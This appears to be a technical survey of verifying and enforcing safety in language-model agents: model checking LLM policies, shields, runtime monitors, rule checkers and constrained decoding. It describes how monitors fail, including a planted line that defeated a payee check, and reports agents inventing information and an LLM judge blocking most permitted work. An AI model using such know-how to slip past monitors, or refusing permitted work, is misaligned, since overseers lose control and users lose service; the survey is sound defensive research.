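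The proof's remaining assumptions fail for a transformer because its weights are shared. For smooth objectives and suitable step sizes, standard theory shows only that the gradient tends to zero, which can happen at a poor policy. No theorem appears to show that reinforcement learning brings a full-size language model to an optimal policy in a sequential task. Earlier work used fine-tuning or reinforcement learning to train language models to explore, and Xu and colleagues describe that work as empirical.

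The training objective can also have the wrong optimum. Developers often add a penalty of strength β for departing from the original model. If π₀(a) is the original probability of answer a and r(a) is its reward, the best policy under the penalty chooses a with probability proportional to π₀(a)·exp(r(a)/β). Suppose the best answer has an original probability of 0.01 and a reward of 1, all other answers have a reward of 0, and β is 0.5. Training that converges to the optimum then gives the best answer a probability of only 7 percent.

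## Verified safety: checking every state the model's choices can reach

If a taxi's policy is fixed and its environment has a finite model, a computer can calculate how likely the taxi is to run out of fuel. Regret bounds and convergence proofs do not provide this probability. The calculation uses the policy's actual choices, so it works regardless of how developers trained the language model that makes them.

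### From a decision problem to a Markov chain

An MDP allows a choice of actions in each state. A fixed policy π determines the action, which reduces the MDP to a Markov chain, a system that moves from state s to state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, π(s)). Probabilistic model checking computes the probability that this chain behaves in a specified way.

Suppose a taxi at the filling station ends its shift with probability 0.5 and otherwise takes a job that leaves it low on fuel. The policy then heads for the station, which the taxi reaches with probability 0.9. With probability 0.1 it runs out of fuel on the way. Let x be the probability of ever running out, starting from the station, and y the same probability starting from low fuel. Then

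x = 0.5·y and y = 0.9·x + 0.1,

which gives x = 1/11, or about 0.09. If the policy instead looked for another passenger first, and the taxi ran out with probability 0.3 before refueling, x would be about 0.23. Any finite chain produces a system of linear equations like this one, with one unknown per state.

Engineers often write such requirements in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL). For the taxi, a requirement might be

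P≤0.1(◇ empty),

where ◇ means "eventually". The formula requires that the probability of the tank ever being empty is at most 0.1. The first policy satisfies it and the second violates it. Storm, the model checker that Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026) present in *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*, takes a model and a formula and computes the probability. The result covers every possible run, including infinitely long ones, and is exact up to a small numerical error, unlike an estimate from sampled runs.

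### Querying the model only in reachable states

Gross and colleagues apply this method to the LLM policy π(s) = O(f(I(s))). Their tool starts from an MDP that the user has written in a modeling language and builds the chain in four steps:

1. It queries π for an action in the initial state.
2. It looks up which states this action can lead to in the MDP, and adds them to the chain with their probabilities.
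3. It repeats both steps for every new state until no new ones appear.
4. It passes the finished chain to Storm together with the PCTL formula.

The chain excludes states the policy can never reach, so the tool needs only one query per reachable state. The tool does not use the language model's internals, so the model's size and architecture affect only the time per query.

The experiments tested five small open models on three tasks, using a laptop-class computer. One was a taxi task with fuel. In Frozen Lake, an agent crosses a 4-by-4 grid of ice with four holes. It moves in the chosen direction, slips to one side, or slips to the other, each with probability one third. In the third task, a trader buys and sells stock and must avoid losing everything. The table gives the computed probabilities of failure, with policies trained by reinforcement learning for comparison.

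| Policy | Taxi runs out of fuel | Agent falls into the water | Trader goes bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 0 | 0.98 | no result in 5 hours |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1 | 0.97 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 1 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 0.18 | 0 |

On the lake, four of the language models almost always fell in. The trained policy fell in with probability 0.18, which is about as low as the risk can be for an agent that maximizes its chance of reaching the goal, because that chance is at most 0.822 (Gross, 2026, *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*).

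The scores illustrate the method but are little evidence of what language models can do now, because the models were tiny by current standards and Gross and colleagues did not try to optimize the prompts. In the 2026 work, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro designed six policies for the same lake, and all of them reached the goal with the maximum probability of 0.822.

Generating the model's answers takes nearly all the computing time. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing before it answers, took 15,276 seconds for the lake's 17 states, or about 15 minutes per state. Llama took 13 seconds in total. Even at one second per answer, a task with a million reachable states would take more than 11 days.

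### A safe policy that never reaches the goal

Under Mistral's policy, the agent has no risk of falling into the water, compared with a risk of 0.18 under the trained policy, but it can never reach the goal. The goal is six moves from the start, so any route to it passes through at least seven squares, and the policy's chain has only four states.

The published numbers are enough to reconstruct the policy. If the agent always chooses "up" in the top row, it hits the edge and stays where it is or slips sideways. It therefore never leaves the row's four squares, and the chain has 2 + 3 + 3 + 2 = 10 transitions, the number Gross and colleagues report. A square-by-square check of the grid shows that no other policy has zero risk. An agent that leaves the top row may end up on a square between two holes, where every action could make it fall in.

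On this lake, then, an agent that takes no risk cannot reach the goal. The trained policy has a risk of 0.18 and a good chance of reaching the goal. An operator who wants the agent to reach the goal has to add that requirement to the specification, for example as P≥0.8(◇ goal), which Mistral's policy violates. Checking this takes almost no extra computation because the chain already exists.

Gemma 3 4B's perfect score in the taxi task has a similar explanation. Each of the 11 states in its chain has a single successor, so the taxi eventually repeats the same states forever. The prompt lists only four movement actions and no pickup action, so a model that follows the prompt never carries a passenger.

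### Policies with memory

The method assumes that the model's choice depends only on the current state, so for most software agents the state would have to be the whole transcript. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model whose context holds L tokens from a vocabulary V generates text as a Markov chain on V^L, the finite set of all L-token texts.

The difficulty is the number of histories. If each of an agent's tool calls can return three results, there are 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, possible histories after 20 calls. At one query per second, checking the model's next action after each one would take 110 years. In Frozen Lake, by contrast, many histories lead to the same square, and the verification tool queries the model only once per square.

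A developer can make the check feasible again with a short summary of the history, like the list of yes-or-no facts that Baheri and Wei use. A summary that can take ten values multiplies the number of states by at most ten. The model must receive the summary instead of the transcript, because details missing from the summary could otherwise change its choice.

Someone also has to write the finite MDP in the first place, and any error in it carries over to the result.

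### Different answers at temperature zero

The chain contains one action per state, so the model has to give the same answer whenever the taxi returns to a state. In practice, setting the temperature to zero often does not ensure this, even though it makes the software always pick the most probable token. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) describes a test in which Qwen3-235B answered the same question 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 answers agreed for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave a physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

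The cause is rounding combined with changing server load. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the numbers can affect the sum. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server processes several users' requests together as a batch, and the batch size affects the order in which it adds numbers. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one ranks higher. The answer to one user can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server.

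A rare change of this kind can overturn a verified result. Suppose Mistral's agent answers "left" instead of "up" on 0.8 percent of its visits to the second square of the top row, the same rate as the rarer birthplace. Each time it answers "left", it has a one-in-three chance of slipping into the hole below. The agent stays in the top row until it falls and keeps returning to this square, so it will fall in with probability 1, after about 1,500 steps on average. A tool that queried each square once would most likely record "up" and compute a risk of 0.

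In *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, Feng and Stiller (2026) planted secrets in language models and exhaustively checked whether any of 4,096 prompts made a model reveal its secret. In one of 48 cases, the verdict depended on whether they ran the prompts in batches or one at a time. Repeating the single-prompt runs in the same order reproduced every output.

Engineers can remove the dependence on batch size by always adding numbers in the same order. With this change, all 1,000 answers in the Thinking Machines test were identical. In a separate speed test, the time for 1,000 requests rose from 26 to 42 seconds. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that another serving program gave up to 18 different outputs in 50 trials in normal mode and only one in deterministic mode. Different hardware or software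 versions can still produce different answers, so a certificate should specify the hardware and software versions it covers.

### Model updates and frozen policies

After a model update, the operator can query the new version in every state of the old chain. If all the actions are the same, the chain is unchanged and the old result still holds. If any action differs, it may lead to states that the old policy never reached, which the tool then has to explore. For the lake this takes at most 17 queries. If the model runs in the cloud, however, the operator may not learn that the provider has changed it.

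One solution is to stop using the language model after the check. The tool has already recorded an action for every reachable state, so the taxi can look up its actions in that record. Server load and updates then have no effect on the policy.

Gross's 2026 method also removes the language model from action selection. The model reads the MDP and the PCTL formula and writes the weights of a small neural network, with at most two hidden layers of 32 neurons. Storm then checks the policy that this network defines. If the policy violates the formula, the language model receives the computed probability and a sample of the network's decisions, and edits the weights. The final network is fixed, so anyone can reproduce the result.

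In one experiment, a taxi had to complete two jobs and, until then, never carry a passenger while it had fewer than 4 units of fuel. All six runs produced a network that met this requirement with probability 1. In one run, the first network already met the requirement, although it chose an optimal action in only 37.9 percent of the states. The language model then corrected the network using a list of optimal actions. This raised the share to 98.4 percent but lowered the probability of meeting the requirement to 0, because the remaining errors affected states that the taxi visited. One round of feedback from the model checker repaired the network.

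Gross also tested six networks on three jobs. The networks had been written for two jobs, and all six completed both with probability 1. Four completed the third job with probability 1, and the other two completed it with probability 0. The first certificate could not have revealed this difference because its formula covered only what happens up to the end of the second job.

### Policies that choose at random

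Many deployed models sample their tokens at random. This causes little difficulty if each action is a single token, because the model's output gives the probability π(a | s) of each action. The chain then moves from s to s′ with probability Σₐ π(a | s)·P(s′ | s, a). Gross and colleagues (2025) did not use this method because their software gave no access to the token probabilities.

If the model reasons in writing first, the probability of "up" is a sum over all the texts that end in "up", which are far too many to list. Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*, explore only the more probable ones. Their method builds a tree of possible texts, follows each token with a probability of at least 0.5 percent, and adds up the probability of everything it cuts off. If p is the true probability of an acceptable text, they prove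 that

p_found ≤ p ≤ p_found + p_cut,

where p_found is the probability of the acceptable texts in the tree and p_cut is the probability of the branches that the method cut. The same interval holds for the probability of a forbidden text. Finding none in the tree therefore shows only that the probability is at most p_cut.

One test of the method used a small model that writes manufacturing plans. One version of the model had 100 percent accuracy on its test set, yet on average 9.3 percent of its probability was in branches that the method cut. For the version with the most training data, the figure was 2.6 percent. For a second model, which writes molecular formulas and has 87 million parameters, the method needed about 13,000 states and eight minutes per prompt, even though it stopped each text after 20 steps. Reasoning models often write thousands of tokens before they act.

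The method covers a single answer and includes no environment. Verifying a taxi would require putting the intervals into the chain. Storm can handle some models whose transition probabilities are known only as intervals, but the uncertainty would accumulate. If 2.6 percent of the probability were unresolved at every decision, up to 41 percent (1 − 0.974²⁰) would be unresolved after 20 decisions.

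### Rice's theorem and finite models

All these methods check a model on a limited set of states or prompts. An agent that reads arbitrary emails needs a guarantee for every possible input, and some people argue that such a guarantee is impossible in principle. They cite Rice's theorem (1953), which is about what programs compute rather than how their code is written. If some programs have a property of this kind and others lack it, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has the property. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) conclude in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned.

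*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) reproduces the proof, which uses the halting problem of deciding whether a given program ever stops. Given any program A and a program B that has the property, one can build a new program that first runs A and, if A stops, behaves like B. Assuming that a program that never answers lacks the property, the new program has it exactly when A stops. An algorithm that decided the property would therefore solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible.

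This construction requires a program that can run any other program for as long as necessary before it answers. A fixed neural network with a limited context and answer length cannot do that, so Rice's theorem does not apply directly. The network always stops and has finitely many possible inputs, so trying them all would decide any property that a program can check on each answer. Even without a limit on the answer's length, the text comes from a Markov chain with finitely many states, and a model checker can compute the probability that the chain ever produces a forbidden phrase.

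Testing every input is infeasible in practice because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ prompts of 1,000 tokens. The theorem becomes relevant again if the limits disappear. Jiang, Hahn and colleagues (2025) prove in *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* that transformers of a common type can carry out any computation if they can write intermediate steps of unlimited length. The same applies to an agent that can store unlimited notes in an external memory and read them back. Melo and colleagues propose requiring that a model always stops and building it from components with proven properties, instead of verifying an arbitrary model afterwards.

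### The cost of checking every input

For a finite network, the remaining question is how much faster a verifier can be than one that tries every input. The best-studied case is the ReLU network, in which each neuron computes a weighted sum z of its inputs and outputs max(0, z). The verifier must decide whether any permitted input leads to a forbidden output.

*Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) proves that deciding whether any allowed input leads a network to a forbidden output is NP-complete, repairing gaps in earlier proofs. Checking a given input is quick, but no algorithm can always find a forbidden case or rule one out in polynomial time unless P = NP. The difficulty is that each neuron has two modes, either passing on its sum or outputting zero. Once every neuron's mode is fixed, the network is linear and the question is easy, but n neurons have 2ⁿ combinations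 of modes. The problem remains NP-hard for networks with a single hidden layer and one output.

The networks in Gross's taxi experiments have 64 such neurons, so there are up to 2⁶⁴ (about 18 quintillion) combinations. Storm could still verify their policies because the largest environment had only 16,496 states.

How hard it is to verify a transformer depends on what the verifier may assume. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, studied the problem of deciding whether a transformer that accepts or rejects texts accepts any text at all. If the arithmetic is exact and the text can have any length, no algorithm can decide this in general. With a limit on the length, the problem is decidable, and NP-complete if the limit counts toward the size of the problem. With a fixed number of bits per value, as on real hardware, it is decidable for texts of any length,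 but takes at least exponential time in the worst case. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) shows that, for an idealized form of attention, the problem also requires exponential memory. One reason is that the shortest text a transformer accepts can be doubly exponentially long in the size of the transformer.

Feng and Stiller considered text-generating models with limits on prompt and answer length. Certifying that no prompt makes a model reveal a secret is co-NP-complete if the model's answers are deterministic, so unless NP = co-NP, some safe models have no proof of safety that is short and quick to check. Random sampling makes the problem harder if the sampled tokens influence later ones, as they do in written reasoning, because the verifier also has to add up the probabilities of every token sequence that leaks the secret.

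These are worst-case results, and a particular network may be easy to verify. They also apply only to methods that always return a yes or no answer. A method that sometimes returns "unknown" can be fast and still be right whenever it certifies a model.

Some restricted architectures are provably easier to certify. Feng and Stiller give a polynomial-time algorithm for deterministic models whose final answer is a choice between two tokens. These models process short stretches of text separately, then combine them in one attention operation over the whole prompt. With two successive layers of such attention, certification can be co-NP-complete, and large language models typically have dozens of layers.

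## Enforced safety: shields and runtime monitors

A component placed between a language model and its environment can enforce a safety property even if nobody has verified the language model. The component checks each proposed action and permits, blocks or replaces it. The guarantee holds even if the language model chooses badly or changes, but it depends on the component's rules and, for shields, on a model of the environment.

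### Rules about sequences of actions

Engineers often write such rules in linear temporal logic (LTL). An LTL formula combines statements about single steps, such as "the agent books a flight", using "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and operators for time. X φ means that φ holds at the next step, G φ means that it holds at every step from now on, and F φ means that it holds now or at some later step. φ U ψ means that ψ eventually holds and that φ holds at every step until then. φ W ψ means the same, except that ψ may never hold, in which case φ must hold forever.

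Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MENTOR*, use an agent that books business trips as their example. One rule requires it to check the distance before it books anything:

¬(train booked ∨ flight booked) W distance checked.

A second rule requires a booking to succeed eventually:

F (train booking confirmed ∨ flight booking confirmed).

The first rule is a safety property and the second a liveness property. An agent that checks the distance and then does nothing obeys only the first.

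A bad prefix is an opening sequence of steps that violates a safety formula no matter how the run continues. Every safety formula in LTL has a finite automaton that reads a run step by step and accepts exactly the bad prefixes (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026, *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*). The automaton for the first booking rule needs three states: no check yet, checked, and violated. The software runs one copy per route, so a check for Toronto–Chicago does not permit a booking for Toronto–Montreal.

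### Monitors and shields

A runtime monitor compares each step with the specification and reports or blocks violations. A shield permits only actions that leave the agent able to stay safe in later steps, so it needs a model of how the environment responds.

Suppose a taxi has 4 units of fuel and is 3 cells from the station. Its tank must never be empty, and every action is a move that uses one unit. A monitor that checks for an empty tank permits a move away from the station, because 3 units remain. The station is now 4 cells away and out of reach. After two more moves the taxi has one unit left, and any further move will empty the tank. The monitor detects the problem only then, when no safe action is left. A shield prevents this by forbidding the first move away from the station.

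The example assumes that the taxi must keep moving. If it could park, the shield would permit the move away, because a parked taxi never runs out of fuel.

### How to compute a shield

For a strict rule, the computation works backward from the violation. It first marks every state with an empty tank as lost. It then also marks as lost every state in which every available action could lead to a lost state, and repeats this step until it finds no new ones. For the taxi, the lost states are those where the fuel is at most the number of moves to the station. The shield permits an action only if it cannot lead to a lost state.

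Every state that remains unmarked has at least one permitted action, and permitted actions lead only to unmarked states. A taxi that starts in an unmarked state therefore never runs out of fuel, whichever permitted actions its policy picks. This proof makes no assumption about the policy, so it also covers a commercial language model that nobody outside the company can inspect. Gross and colleagues verified a fixed policy, so one changed answer could invalidate their result. Computing the shield also requires no queries to the language model.

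The computation requires a model of only the parts of the environment that matter for safety. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) describes this reduction as the first step of its method. A fuel shield for the taxi can ignore the passenger, which reduces the 5,500 states to 275 combinations of position and fuel level.

Their software, Tempest, also handles uncertain outcomes. It computes the risk of each action as

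risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a)·m(s′), summed over s′,

where m(s′) is the lowest probability of a violation that any policy can achieve from s′. The shield permits actions whose risk is at most a chosen threshold. If every action exceeds the threshold, it permits the least risky one. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of permitted actions before it chooses, while a post-shield checks the choice and replaces it if necessary. A language model can ignore a list in its prompt, so the surrounding software has to check its choice in any case.

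### Tolerating some risk

A strict shield can make a task impossible. In Frozen Lake, it would keep the agent in the top row forever, so an operator who wants the agent to reach the goal has to accept some risk.

A threshold on the risk of each action does not limit the total risk. Suppose the threshold is 5 percent, and on each of 20 trips the taxi can take a shortcut that carries a 5 percent risk of a breakdown. Each shortcut is within the threshold, but if the taxi always takes the shortcut, the probability that it breaks down is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that a widely used family of probabilistic shields has this weakness.

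An ideal shield would make every policy safe and leave already safe policies unchanged. Strict shields, which tolerate no risk, do both. Heck and colleagues also prove that shields tolerating some risk cannot always do both. For any tolerance strictly between 0 and 1, they construct a five-state decision problem in which no shield does.

A taxi example illustrates their proof. Traffic sends the taxi north or south with equal probability. In each district it can refuel or take a shortcut that always strands it, and the operator tolerates a 50 percent chance of being stranded. A policy that takes the shortcut only in the north or only in the south is therefore acceptable. To leave both of these policies unchanged, the shield must permit both shortcuts. But then it also permits a policy that takes the shortcut in both districts and is always stranded. The shield can't rule this policy out because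 it has information only about the district the taxi is in, not about what the policy would have done in the other one.

Heck and colleagues describe three compromises. An optimistic shield assumes that the policy would have acted as safely as possible in situations that did not occur. It leaves every safe policy unchanged, but the total risk can exceed the limit. A pessimistic shield assumes the worst about those situations, so it makes every policy safe but blocks many actions. In their experiments, it permitted the same actions as a strict shield. A saturated shield divides the permitted risk in advance, for example by allowing the shortcut only in the north. It is safe, but permitting any further policy would make it unsafe.

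Saturated shields always exist, but Heck and colleagues have no algorithm that computes one directly. To approach one, they start with a shield that permits only the safest actions, then go through recorded decisions one at a time, adding each if the worst-case risk stays within the limit. The shield may change only between episodes. If it changed during a trip, it would permit the shortcut in whichever district the taxi had reached, and the taxi would be stranded every time.

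### What "sound" and "optimal" mean for robust shields

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues avoid this obstacle by requiring more information from the agent. Their shield keeps a violation budget, which starts at the tolerated probability. With each action, the agent assigns a budget to every possible next state, and the expected value of these budgets must not exceed the current budget. In the taxi example, the budget starts at 0.5. Assigning 1 to the north and 0 to the south is allowed, because 0.5·1 + 0.5·0 = 0.5, but assigning 1 to both is not. A language model that outputs only an action does not assign budgets, so other software would have to assign them.

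Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that this shield is sound, meaning that every policy that complies with it obeys the safety formula with at least the required probability. They also prove that it is optimal, meaning that for every safe policy there is a compliant one that earns as much reward, or almost as much if the shield's risk estimates are only approximate. The proof of optimality requires that any simplification of the environment preserve enough of the history. Neither result implies that the agent will find a good policy.

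The shield is robust because its environment model gives a range for each transition probability, and the proof covers the worst case within these ranges. When engineers estimate the ranges from samples, the guarantee holds only at the confidence level of those estimates. For example, they might be 95 percent confident that the chance of a violation is at most 5 percent.

All the ranges have to be correct at once, which makes them wide. Suppose a taxi made the same move 1,000 times without breaking down. For that move alone, the method's 95 percent interval puts the upper limit on the breakdown probability at 0.37 percent. The reduced taxi model, with 275 states and six actions, has up to 275²·6, or about 450,000, transitions. Requiring 95 percent confidence in all of them together raises the upper limit to 1.7 percent. If every trip needs 20 moves with this limit, the worst-case risk is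 28 percent, so no shield can guarantee a risk of at most 5 percent from these data.

Samples also cannot prove that a transition never happens. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore assume either that the possible transitions are known or that each possible transition has a known minimum probability. In their simulations, the robust shields met the required probability, but shields that treated the estimated probabilities as exact often missed it when samples were small or medium-sized. Each measurement used only 15 episodes, so the theorem is stronger evidence than the simulations.

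Shielding without an environment model is possible but gives a weaker guarantee. *PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) replaces the model with a learned estimate of future cost. It bounds only the expected cost, and the bound grows with the estimate's largest error. That error is hard to determine for a neural network.

### Rule checkers for language model agents

Transition probabilities are rarely known for an agent that books trips or issues refunds, so most systems for such agents check rules against the record of tool calls. These systems differ in how much they rely on another language model.

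AgentSpec is a small language for writing rules. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response, such as blocking a call. People write the rules, sometimes with help from a language model, and a deterministic program checks them. Dantas and colleagues report that AgentSpec prevented more than 90 percent of unsafe executions by coding agents and added milliseconds of running time per rule.

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) describes ContrAgent, which uses contracts that pair an assumption about the environment with a guarantee about the agent, both written in LTL for finite runs. For example, the assumption may be that a policy service supplies valid refund limits, and the guarantee that no refund exceeds them. A language model can draft the contracts, and the software translates them back into ordinary language for a person to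 review. At runtime, a deterministic program evaluates every condition by matching patterns and updating counters. Xiao and colleagues contrast this with ShieldAgent, which compiles policy documents into probabilistic rule circuits, and with ProbGuard, which estimates the risk of future violations.

MENTOR comes closer to a shield in the strict sense. It translates a company's manual into LTL and treats the work as a game in which the agent chooses the calls and the environment determines the results. An algorithm then uses this game to compute which calls are unsafe and which make progress. Suppose an agent may unlock an account but must lock it again before finishing, and locking requires an approval that a manager might refuse. A monitor permits the unlocking because the manager might approve, while a game-based shield forbids it until the manager has approved.

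MENTOR checks the order of calls and their arguments deterministically, but one language model translates the manual beforehand, and another labels the task description and any tool results written in ordinary language. If the second model labels a routine trip as urgent, the deterministic check may permit a business-class ticket that the manual forbids. Anand and colleagues acknowledge that their translation procedure does not guarantee correct rules either. Every system in this group shares that problem.

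### Runtime verification on shared benchmarks

In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, a comparison published in November 2026, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues tested how well five general rules detect harmful behavior in recorded runs from existing benchmarks. Each rule requires an approval before a certain kind of risky action, such as a payment or a deletion. The researchers wrote the rules in a temporal logic that can also refer to data and elapsed time, and checked them with an existing monitor called MonPoly.

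| Recorded runs | Share in which a rule was violated |
|---|---|
| STAC, chains of calls that lead to harm | 71.8% |
| AgentDojo, successful attacks on GPT-4o | 70.1% |
| AgentDojo, harmless GPT-4o runs | 29.3% |
| R-Judge, unsafe records | 23.6% |
| R-Judge, safe records | 16.3% |

A monitor that interrupts 29 percent of harmless runs is hardly usable for automatic blocking. The recordings lacked the necessary information. None of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs contained an explicit approval, so the rules amounted to "flag every payment", which a keyword list could do equally well. Two other monitors flagged exactly the same STAC chains, which indicates that the logic engine was not the problem.

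A more precise rule used more of the history, flagging a bank transfer only if the payee had not appeared in earlier account data. This lowered the share of harmless runs that were flagged from 44 to 24 percent, while detection of successful attacks fell from 79 to 70 percent. An attacker who can write into the agent's record can also make a payee look familiar. In tests, one planted line defeated the simple version of this check in 94 percent of the runs it had flagged. Accepting only payees from the results of lookups the agent had actually made reduced that rate to zero, with no loss of detection.

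The results also depend heavily on the rules. On the R-Judge records, Xiao and colleagues detected 87 percent of the unsafe cases, with few false alarms, using contracts based on the benchmark's list of risks. Such contracts may do worse on risks outside that list. Kekatos and colleagues replayed finished runs, so their figures do not show what an agent would have done after being blocked.

### Why monitors cannot enforce liveness in general

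A monitor can enforce a safety property because there is a last moment before the violation at which it can intervene. Liveness properties have no bad prefixes, so no such moment exists. Consider the rule that a confirmation must follow every refund:

G (refund → F confirmation).

An agent that issues a refund and then spends a week reading emails has not yet violated this rule, because it may still send the confirmation.

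One solution is to require the confirmation as the agent's next action, which turns the rule into a safety property. Another is to check for open duties when the session ends. MENTOR rejects the agent's command to finish while a duty is open, unless the agent has reached its call limit. ContrAgent reminds the agent of open duties and records a failure if they remain open.

Neither method makes the agent send the confirmation. A component that sends it on the agent's behalf could guarantee that it is sent, assuming the mail system works. The guarantee would then come from that component, which acts as a second controller and can complete part of the task itself.

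### Blocking unsafe actions and completing tasks

Blocking most unsafe actions does not ensure that an agent completes its tasks safely. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Verifier Tax* using τ-Bench, a benchmark in which agents handle requests from simulated airline and retail customers under written procedures. They used two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. In the supervised version, the same model also acted as a verifier, with the procedures in its prompt, and could reject each proposed action. The verifier intercepted up to 94 percent of rule-breaking proposals, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 percent of tasks both correctly and without a violation.

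| Model and tasks | Safely completed, no verifier | Safely completed, with verifier | All completed, with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 0.0% | 0.0% | 23.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 0.0% | 0.6% | 21.5% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 0.7% | 4.7% | 25.3% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 2.6% | 2.9% | 5.5% |

The main cause was that the agents invented information that the procedures required them to get from the customer or a tool. After a rejection, they also rarely found a permitted way to complete the task.

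Dantas and colleagues list this result under the claim that enforcement reduces safe completion, but the table shows no reduction. Safe completion was already close to zero without the verifier. Agents supervised by the verifier did use 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens.

The experiment also provides little evidence about deterministic monitors, because a language model did the checking. After three rejections in a row, the software let the next action through, but this happened in only 28 of 1,980 supervised episodes. With the verifier, GPT-OSS-20B completed about 72 retail tasks unsafely, so the verifier itself must have approved the violation in at least 44 of them. Dantas and colleagues found no independent replication and rate the certainty of the evidence as very low. Both models are far weaker than the best current agents.

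Other experiments suggest that agents can remain useful if the enforcing component responds to a blocked action with instructions for what to do instead. When ContrAgent blocks a refund, for example, it can return an instruction to check the policy first. Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent with Gemini 2.5 Flash on SOPBench, which covers customer service in seven fields. They measured success as the share of permitted tasks the agent completed and safety as the share of forbidden tasks correctly blocked.

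| Method | Success | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 91% | 32% |
| Rules in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| Second language model as judge | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

The language model judge was just as safe as ContrAgent but blocked most of the permitted work. With a weaker Gemini model, safety fell to 45 percent when the rules were in the prompt but stayed at 98 percent with ContrAgent. SOPBench measures success and safety on different tasks, so these figures are not directly comparable with τ-Bench's. ContrAgent grew out of software from Sponsio Labs, where two of the three researchers also work.

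MENTOR's advice had more uneven effects. On retail tasks adapted from the related benchmark τ²-bench, GPT-5.4 mini handled 40 percent of tasks correctly in all five attempts with the advice, up from 21 percent. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the share rose only from 23 to 26 percent, which is within the margin of error. For Gemma 4, it was 16 percent without protection, 19 percent with AgentSpec and 40 percent with MENTOR, although Anand and colleagues had generated the AgentSpec rules themselves. Without advice on how to proceed, agents often repeated the blocked call.

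Replacing a forbidden action can also improve task performance. Agent-C restricts what the model can write so that it produces a permitted call instead of a forbidden one. According to Dantas and colleagues, it raised GPT-5's rate of rule-compliant behavior from 83.7 to 100 percent and its task success from 66.1 to 70.6 percent.

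## Constrained decoding: limiting what the model can write

Constrained decoding restricts a language model while it is writing, whereas monitors and shields act only after it has proposed an action. At every token, the software sets the probability of disallowed tokens to zero, so the finished output obeys a formal rule. The simplest rules concern only the form of the text.

### How a mask works

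Suppose a taxi's control program accepts three commands: "drive north", "drive south" and "refuel". These commands form the permitted language L. A finite automaton for L has a state for each stage of writing, such as "nothing yet", "drive" and "command complete". After "drive", the model might give "north" a probability of 0.5, "to" 0.3 and "south" 0.2. The automaton has no transition for "to", so the software sets that word's probability to zero and divides the other two probabilities by their sum, 0.7. "North" now has a probability of 0.71 and "south" 0.29.

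If p(y | x) is the model's probability for token y after the text x, the masked probability is

q(y | x) = p(y | x)/Z if xy is the beginning of some text in L, and 0 otherwise,

where Z is the total probability of the permitted tokens. The token that ends the text is permitted only if x itself is in L.

An automaton is enough for a list of commands. Nested structures, such as program code with matching brackets, need a context-free grammar, whose parser also keeps track of the open brackets. The model's tokens often do not match the words of the grammar. A model may write "north" as "nor" and "th", and a single token can contain the end of one word and the start of the next. Park, Zhou and D'Antoni (2025) point out in *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* that a sound mask depends on working out how the tokens line up with the grammar's words, which is hard to do efficiently.

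### What the guarantee covers

Constrained decoding guarantees that every completed output belongs to L. The proof uses the invariant that the text so far is always the beginning of some text in L. Every permitted token preserves this invariant, and the model can stop only when the text is in L. The guarantee holds whatever the model's weights are. In the LLM policy π(s) = O(f(I(s))), the parser O therefore never receives a completed answer it cannot parse.

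The guarantee does not ensure that the model finishes its output. If a grammar sets no limit on the digits of a number, the model can add digits forever, and cutting the text off at a token limit leaves an unfinished command. The guarantee also does not ensure that the action is good, or that it is safe in the current state. "Drive south" is in L even when the passenger is waiting in the north. L contains the same three commands when the taxi has just enough fuel to reach a station in the south, and "drive north" would then strand it.

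### Masking changes the model's choices

A mask can also change which of the permitted commands the model chooses. Suppose a taxi accepts only "drive home" and "refuel now". The model starts with "drive" 90 percent of the time, but then almost always continues with "to the station", which the taxi does not accept. The table shows the effect.

| First word | Model's probability | Probability of a valid continuation | Chosen with masking | Chosen by the model, given a valid command |
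|---|---|---|---|---|
| drive | 0.9 | 0.01 | 90% | 9% |
| refuel | 0.1 | 0.9 | 10% | 91% |

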